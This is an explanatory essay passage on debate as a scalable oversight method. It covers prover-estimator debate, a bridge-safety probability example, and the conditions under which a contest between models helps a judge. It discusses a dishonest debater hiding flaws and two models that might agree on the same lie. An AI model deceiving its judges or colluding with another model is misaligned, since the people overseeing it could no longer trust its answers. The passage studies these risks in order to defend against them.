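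Giving the honest side more time isn't a practical answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory let the honest debater use an impossibly large amount of computation. They designed versions in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a liar who has far more. But a liar might still choose an argument whose flaw would take an unmanageable amount of computation to find.

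*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's job. The first model, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. The prover must then choose one claim's probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way.

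In the bridge example, the estimator might give each calculation a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which is far too low to declare a bridge safe. To defend its argument, the prover has to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the error is either.

The same sum would also defeat an honest prover whose 1,000 calculations were all correct. The method therefore helps an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A few independent load tests might give a stable argument for the bridge when a long chain of calculations doesn't. If no stable argument exists, the judge may fail to learn that a safe bridge is safe. But in theory an honest estimator can still defeat a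 false argument that an unsafe bridge is safe, and accepting that argument would be the worse mistake.

### When a contest helps

A contest helps only if the opponent can find what is wrong and has a reason to point it out. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But ability is not enough without a reason to use it, since two politicians who have both taken money from the same industry can debate without either mentioning it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models for honesty instead of making one lose, but they feared that the two would agree on the same lie.

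The disagreement must also come down to something the judge can check, such as a quotation, a pixel or a single number. An opponent who says "that is false" gives the judge only a second opinion. If the judge can't test either opinion, he may decide based on length, confidence or charm.

Finally, the judge must not gain from being pleased. Plato's doctor was able and had every reason to expose the cook, but the jury of children couldn't check his claims and had been eating the cook's sweets. Even a judge with no such interest can be biased, as Kenton and colleagues' judge was in favor of long objections.

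Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe what they want to hear, and suggest using several judges or training people to judge better. Carro and colleagues found some support for using several judges. When groups decided by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But a man who asks a chatbot whether he treated his brother fairly is the only judge of his own case, and a second chatbot arguing the brother's side would have only the man's account to work from.
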